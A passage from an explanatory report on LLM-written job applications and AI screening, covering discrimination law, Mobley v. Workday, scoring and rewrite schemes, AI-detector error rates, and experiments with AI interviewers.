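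Tailoring becomes more valuable when employers share a screener, because an edit that corrects a misreading, or a dishonest edit that works, helps the applicant with all of them. Applicants in the pymetrics study couldn't try again so easily, because the vendor reused their game results for 330 days.

All of this is still conjecture for LLM resume screeners. Two employers using the same model may give it different instructions or connect it to different software, which could make their mistakes less alike.

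### What US discrimination law covers

No law discussed here specifically bans a preference for one writing style or one company's LLM. The table shows the extent to which each law could apply to such a preference as of December 2026.

| Rule | In force | Could it reach a bias tied to style? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Yes | Yes, if the bias disadvantages a protected group |
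| New York City's Local Law 144 | Since July 2023 | Only as a gap between groups in an audit |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | From 1 January 2027 | Indirectly, through information and appeals |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027 | Indirectly, through explanations |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 | Possibly, through risk management |

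Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Under disparate impact theory, an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that screens out far more of one group, unless the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Regulators usually start with the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. The three-point difference in polish described above would produce selection rates that fail this test at either cut-off.

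A second-language writer might therefore have a claim if a preference for polished English screened out people of her national origin. The employer could reply that the job requires good written English, an argument that is more convincing for a copywriting job than for a welding job. A person who refuses to use AI would have no claim on that ground, because the law doesn't protect people based on the software they use.

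Disparate impact claims have also become less certain. Bommasani and colleagues note that Executive Order 14281, from 2025, put the theory under scrutiny, and they consider the order's effect on future policy unclear. Private plaintiffs can still sue, though, because an executive order can't repeal a statute.

The most important current case is Mobley v. Workday, which Derek Mobley filed in 2023 after he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that in June 2026 a federal judge let claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination continue but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. She also held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from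 its California headquarters. Workday denies discriminating, and the ruling doesn't decide whether it did.

The disability claim is the most relevant to tailoring. It alleges that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment. If a court accepts that argument, a future plaintiff might argue that certain wording is a proxy for national origin or age. She would still need evidence that the software responds to that wording and that this response disadvantages the group. Applicants rarely have access to either kind of evidence.

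### City and state rules

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits compare groups defined by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they could detect a preference for polished writing only if it produced a gap between those groups. They don't compare people who used an LLM with people who didn't.

A gap between racial groups can disappear in an audit that pools many jobs. Across all the pymetrics data, Black applicants' selection rate was 90% of White applicants', which passes the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, about 11% of jobs showed adverse impact on Black applicants. New York's guidance lets vendors pool data from several employers. Employers also have discretion to decide whether the law covers them, which has weakened compliance.

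California's privacy rules cover hiring and admissions, but only at businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An employer whose recruiter opens the top 60 of 400 applications might meet that standard for those 60, but it is much less clear whether the employer meets it for the 340 that nobody opens.

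Where the rules do apply, applicants can learn how the software used their information. They can also opt out or appeal to a person, unless the employer uses the software solely to assess ability to do the job and it works without unlawful discrimination. That exception could cover many resume screeners. Separately, California's civil rights regulations have applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools since October 2025.

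Colorado's law reaches further. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before the old law took effect. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the new law covers software that only assists decisions about jobs or college places, if its output has more than a trivial influence on the outcome. Rejected applicants must get a plain-language account of the software's role and can ask how to correct false data.

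The right to correction would help the accountant if a parser had deleted one of her jobs. It excludes scores and opinions, so it wouldn't help if the software had read everything correctly and given her a low score for her phrasing.

It is uncertain how strictly Colorado will enforce the law at first. Mills reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that enforcement was on hold after the AI company xAI challenged the earlier law. But Crenshaw says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, that the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, which suggests some enforcement from January.

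### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The law's list of these systems, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or determines admission to education at any level. The list doesn't mention research grants, so triage like the "la Caixa" Foundation's probably falls outside it.

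These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). They include risk management, data governance and human oversight. A vendor that takes them seriously might test whether writing style affects its product's results, especially if style varies with ethnicity or first language, but Annex III lists uses of AI and doesn't name particular biases.

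The European Commission has published examples of how it interprets the list. Software that ranks CVs is high-risk, as is software that scores applicants' answers partly on their language. Software that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt, although a parsing error at that stage can hide an applicant's experience from recruiters. Tools that help candidates tailor their CVs also fall outside the high-risk category, because candidates use them outside the employer's selection process.

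Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an employer can't avoid the high-risk category just by having a person review the AI's output, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the rules may also apply to American and British companies that use AI to assess candidates based in the EU.

### False statements by applicants

Applicants are responsible for what they submit, even if an LLM wrote it. If a model inflates a claim and the applicant sends it, the employer can usually withdraw the offer, or dismiss her if it finds out after hiring her. Fraud generally requires dishonesty, so an exaggeration she failed to notice is unlikely to be a crime.

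Deliberate lies in an application can be crimes. In Britain, Jon Andrewes went to prison in 2017 after inventing degrees and experience to become chief executive of a hospice. In the US, it is a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, which can include lies in a grant application. Hidden text is not exempt, so a false qualification in white type carries the same risk as a visible one.

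## Whether written applications can be repaired or should be replaced

A recruiter with 400 applications to sort this week can try to get more information from them or rely on something else, because prosecuting a liar years later doesn't help her sort them.

Whether to repair or replace written applications depends on what has gone wrong. A more careful screener would correct the low ranking of the accountant who described her skills in her own words, but it wouldn't expose the one who claimed skills he lacks.

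### Scoring facts instead of wording

One repair is to have an LLM extract the facts from each resume and have fixed code score them against criteria the employer chose in advance. "Collected unpaid customer invoices" and "managed accounts receivable" then earn the same points if the LLM recognises both. Roy and colleagues found that not every model does this reliably.

A fixed list of criteria also can't separate the people who meet all of them. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied applications for a junior programming job in which about 1,400 applicants shared the top score from a keyword-based program. An LLM that recognised more synonyms would probably have given even more applicants the top score.

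A second repair is to have the employer's own LLM rewrite every resume in one style before scoring it, so that applicants gain little from polishing. But the LLM may drop or invent facts. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, cites experiments in which stricter instructions and human checks each reduced unsupported claims in resumes, but neither removed every subtle error. Applicants who use an LLM themselves can check the result, but nobody who knows the facts sees the employer's version.

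Employers can also test a screener by rewording old applications one at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and counting how many cross the cut-off. They should first score the original applications twice, because some scores change even when the text doesn't. If 4 out of 100 applications cross the cut-off on a second scoring and 15 do after rewording, the wording accounts for about 11. The test costs little, but it only detects the problem and doesn't fix it. Employers need to repeat it whenever the model or its instructions change, since Castleman and colleagues found that rephrasing the instructions alone could change the results.

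The same test shows how large a difference in scores has to be before it means much. Suppose rewording typically moves a score by 3 points, and a recruiter has 60 interviews to offer. If 45 applicants are more than 3 points above the cut-off and 40 are within 3 points of it, she can invite the 45 and treat the 40 as tied. She can then fill the last 15 places by reading those 40 resumes, which takes 80 minutes at two minutes each. Wording will still influence her choices, but it will no longer decide those places automatically through small differences in score.

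### Giving every applicant a second rewrite

*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less drastic form of rewriting for cases where some applicants have better LLMs than others. The employer's LLM rewrites each resume, the software scores both versions, and the higher score counts. An applicant therefore loses nothing if the rewrite is worse.

Suppose two equally qualified accountants would both miss the cut-off with the resumes they wrote themselves. One has a good LLM whose rewrite has an 80% chance of passing. The other has a weaker one, with a 40% chance. The employer's rewrite of either resume has a 50% chance. If $g$ is the chance for the applicant's rewrite and $h$ is the chance for the employer's, at least one version passes with probability

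$$1-(1-g)(1-h).$$

The first accountant's chance rises from 80% to 90% and the second's from 40% to 70%, so the gap between them falls from 40 points to 20. In general, the scheme multiplies the gap by $1-h$:

$$\bigl[1-(1-g_1)(1-h)\bigr]-\bigl[1-(1-g_2)(1-h)\bigr]=(1-h)(g_1-g_2).$$

This arithmetic depends on several assumptions. Rewriting changes only style, never facts, and the employer's LLM completely replaces the style of the version it receives. The two groups of applicants start with equally good resumes. Applicants submit whichever version scores higher, so they must know which one does without seeing the scoring program. The employer uses the lowest cut-off that keeps out every unqualified applicant.

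Cohen and colleagues prove that if the cut-off stays the same, the scheme never widens the gap between equally qualified applicants and never lowers the share of qualified applicants who pass. The cut-off will stay the same if the employer's LLM is no better than the best one applicants use, because the cut-off must already exclude unqualified applicants who use that LLM. If the employer's LLM is better, it could lift some unqualified applicants over the cut-off. The employer would then have to raise the cut-off, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

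The employer can also rewrite each resume several times. In the example, each extra rewrite halves the gap, to 10 points and then 5. Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap eventually disappears, but this result requires the employer's LLM to be at least as good as the applicants' best one. An employer can be sure of both results only if the two LLMs are equally good, which is hard to arrange without knowing what applicants use.

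Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on 520 resumes from designers and project managers. The employer and half of the applicants had GPT-4o, and the other applicants had a weaker model or none.

| Job and weaker group's LLM | Qualified applicants accepted, before and after | Gap between groups in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Designer, none | 22%, 38% | 27, 1 |
| Designer, GPT-3.5 | 26%, 30% | 15, 8 |
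| Designer, GPT-4o mini | 33%, 36% | 0, −1 |
| Project manager, none | 11%, 14% | 10, 5 |
| Project manager, GPT-3.5 | 9%, 11% | 9, 8 |
| Project manager, GPT-4o mini | 12%, 13% | 4, 3 |

The scheme helped most when half of the applicants had no LLM. GPT-4o mini was free at the time, and applicants who used it already did almost as well as those who used GPT-4o, so the scheme had little left to correct. Most qualified people still failed in every case because the cut-off was strict. The scoring program compared words, and an LLM judge might respond differently to the rewrites. The scheme also does nothing about the second accountant, whose false claims would appear in both versions.

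### Bans and false accusations

An employer or university could instead ban AI writing and use a detector to enforce the ban. College Recruiter calls detectors error-prone but gives no error rate. The study of the public policy programme provides error rates because its detectors were also run on essays written before applicants could have used ChatGPT.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and half of them obey the ban. The table applies the rates from that study to the 5,000 honest applicants. The last row is calculated as if each applicant sent one essay.

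| Method | Honest applications flagged | Honest applicants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, AI-written | 0.2% to 0.5% | 10 to 25 |
| GPTZero, AI-written | 0.5% to 1.4% | 25 to 70 |
| GPTZero, AI-written or mixed | 2.9% to 4.3% | 145 to 215 |
| Admissions officers' suspicion | About 33% | About 1,670 |

If all 10,000 obeyed, the numbers would double. With GPTZero, a ban that also covers partly AI-written text would flag three to six times as many innocent people as a ban on only text written mainly by AI. These rates come from essays, and a detector could easily do worse on resumes, which contain few full sentences and many stock phrases.

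Human suspicion is by far the least reliable method in the table. *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they thought were AI. A single mistake would put a recruiter in that 90%, so the figure doesn't show what share of candidates were wrongly rejected, but it does suggest that such mistakes are common.

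A ban without enforcement may favour the people who ignore it. If an applicant has a chance $p$ of success without AI and $r$ with it, and the employer rejects her if it catches her, breaking the rule pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below

$$1-\frac{p}{r}.$$

If using AI raises an applicant's chance of success from 10% to 14%, she gains by breaking a ban on it unless the risk of getting caught is at least 29%. Applicants who obey the ban then lose out. In the policy programme, though, applicants who broke the ban don't seem to have gained from it.

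### Relying on other evidence

The alternatives to written applications try to make applicants show something that an LLM can't easily write for them.

A work sample asks the applicant to do a small part of the job. If our two accountants each had to reconcile a set of accounts, the second would struggle however good his resume was. Aka and colleagues cite decades of personnel research in which structured assessments predicted job performance better than resumes did. The main drawback is the time applicants spend. If 400 people each spend an hour on the task, one vacancy takes 400 hours of unpaid work. An applicant who does the task at home can also give it to an LLM.

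Employers can check some credentials with whoever issued them, such as a university or licensing body. This would catch an invented degree, but it can't verify skills that nobody certifies, such as stakeholder management. It also favours people who already have a formal record. In Aka and colleagues' experiment, the applicants who ranked much higher on an AI interview than on their resumes had an average of 2.7 years of experience, compared with 5.6 for those who ranked much lower. An employer who relied more on track records would miss many of the first group. Applicants can respond by collecting easy certificates, which are genuine but don't show much.

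With a limit on applications, people again have to give something up to send each one. If 1,000 people each apply for 100 of 1,000 jobs, the average employer gets 100 applications. If each person can apply for only 10, the average falls to 10, all from people who passed up other jobs to apply. NIH can enforce its limit on proposals because it controls the whole process, but a single employer can't limit what people send elsewhere. A limit also hurts people who need many attempts to get one offer, and some applicants would open extra accounts to get around it. Even without a limit to evade, about 2,300 of the 36,838 applications in Aka and colleagues' experiment came from people who had applied more than once.

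A lottery among nearly equal applicants stops tiny differences in wording from deciding who gets through. If a recruiter drew 35 names from the 1,400 programmers with the top resume score, each would have a 2.5% chance. Nobody in that group could improve their odds by polishing their resume further. But everyone outside it would still have a reason to polish their resume or lie to get in, so a lottery works best after a test that is hard to fake. A lottery also discards any real information about which of the tied applicants is better.

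### Two experiments with AI interviewers

Interviews used to be too expensive to offer to every applicant, but an AI interviewer can talk to thousands. Aka and colleagues tested one built by micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the researchers. It interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and sets a short coding task for technical jobs. It gives the recruiter a report that rates each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior".

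In the larger of the two experiments, 34,493 people applied for the junior programming job. The researchers randomly assigned about a quarter of them to ordinary resume screening and invited the rest to an AI interview. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group, and a hiring manager interviewed all 70 without knowing which group they came from. Of the finalists from the AI interview group, 19 (54%) passed, compared with 12 (34%) from the resume screening group.

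A 20-point gap would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Adjusting for resume scores and other differences raises the estimate to 26 points and makes it statistically significant. But recruiters had more applicants to choose from in the AI interview group, which might explain up to 4.5 points of the gap.

The smaller experiment avoids that problem. All 1,108 applicants completed the AI interview, but only half of the files that went to recruiters included the report. When recruiters saw it, 46% of their finalists passed the final interview, compared with 29% when they didn't. A gap this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

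Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that the interview revealed something the resumes didn't. But the researchers measured success by another interview, and a person who talks well about programming might pass both and still be bad at the job. They also studied only junior technical jobs, where they expect AI interviews to help most.

Part of the benefit came from checking applicants' claims about their skills, which rewriting the applications would not have done. About 21% of the people who completed the interview in the larger experiment had listed at least one required skill that the AI rated "Not Familiar", and 7.5% received that rating on all three required skills they had listed. An independent developer who reviewed 60 transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's ratings and was stricter whenever they disagreed.

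Three quarters of the applicants invited to the interview never completed it. Aka and colleagues estimate that the interview saved recruiters 78 hours of work but took about 4,170 hours of applicants' time, or 53 hours for each hour saved.

Some of the time applicants spend on the interview may be informative, as the hours once spent on a letter were. Five months later, 21% of the people who had completed the interview and failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. Those who completed it may simply have been looking harder for work. But a parent with two jobs may want the position just as much and not have 40 minutes for an interview.

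Long interviews can also drive away good applicants. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to different kinds of interview or to none. Asking people to record their answers without an interviewer reduced the number who continued by 53%, while a live online interview reduced it by 20%. Recorded interviews put off many of the most qualified people, and women more than men. Still, a commercial AI tool's scores of the interviews predicted employment a year later at least twice as well as recruiters' scores or resume-based measures.

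*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the best-known experiment on AI interviews, covered about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. It didn't test an alternative to resumes, because applicants had to pass an initial screening before they were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Everyone also took a standardised test, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

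Applicants assigned to AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those assigned to a person (9.73% versus 8.70%). They were also 17% more likely to get the job and stay for at least a month. Most of that increase comes from the extra offers, but the extra hires don't seem to have been worse. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

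This experiment shows that an AI can replace a human interviewer for this kind of job, which makes it cheaper to interview more people. It can't show whether interviews work better than resumes, because it compares only interviews. The savings are smaller than they look because recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

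When applicants in the same experiment could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* uses these data to build a model in which employers learn to treat the choice as a signal. In this model, stronger applicants gain, and weaker ones do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

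### Live AI help in interviews

Applicants can tailor spoken answers as well as written ones. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI interviews, found that some applicants deliberately used certain keywords, had LLMs write their answers or let a voice bot deliver them. One Reddit comment advised people to "just let AI talk to AI". If that becomes easy, completing a 40-minute interview will be no better a sign of interest in a job than sending a tailored letter is now.

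AI interviewers may also be easy to mislead about some things. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports on a study that found these interviewers can't tell when candidates exaggerate. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Aka and colleagues' results. An AI can ask a programmer questions that have right answers, but it can't easily check her story about leading a team.

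Employers worry about cheating, though little good evidence shows how common it is. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) cites a survey by the Institute of Student Employers in which 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct in recruitment. That figure includes unconfirmed suspicions and misconduct that didn't involve AI. In the first version of their paper, Aka and colleagues explain that recruiters disqualified people who kept their video off during the AI interview or were seen using other tabs or devices. A device outside the camera's view would be much harder to notice.

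One response is to allow AI and test what the applicant does with it. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) suggests judging how candidates break down a problem, check the AI's output, and explain and change the result. This makes sense when the job involves AI, and it removes the advantage of secret help. But Rumage (2026), in *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?*, reports that technology companies are still divided over allowing AI in coding tests.

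The other response is to interview applicants in person. Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the company would introduce at least one in-person round. In a survey by Greenhouse, described in Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026), more than half of employers had added another human interview, which slowed hiring. Hidden help is much harder to use in person, but an employer who can meet only five of 400 applicants has to choose those five at least partly by what they wrote, unless she tests or interviews everyone first.
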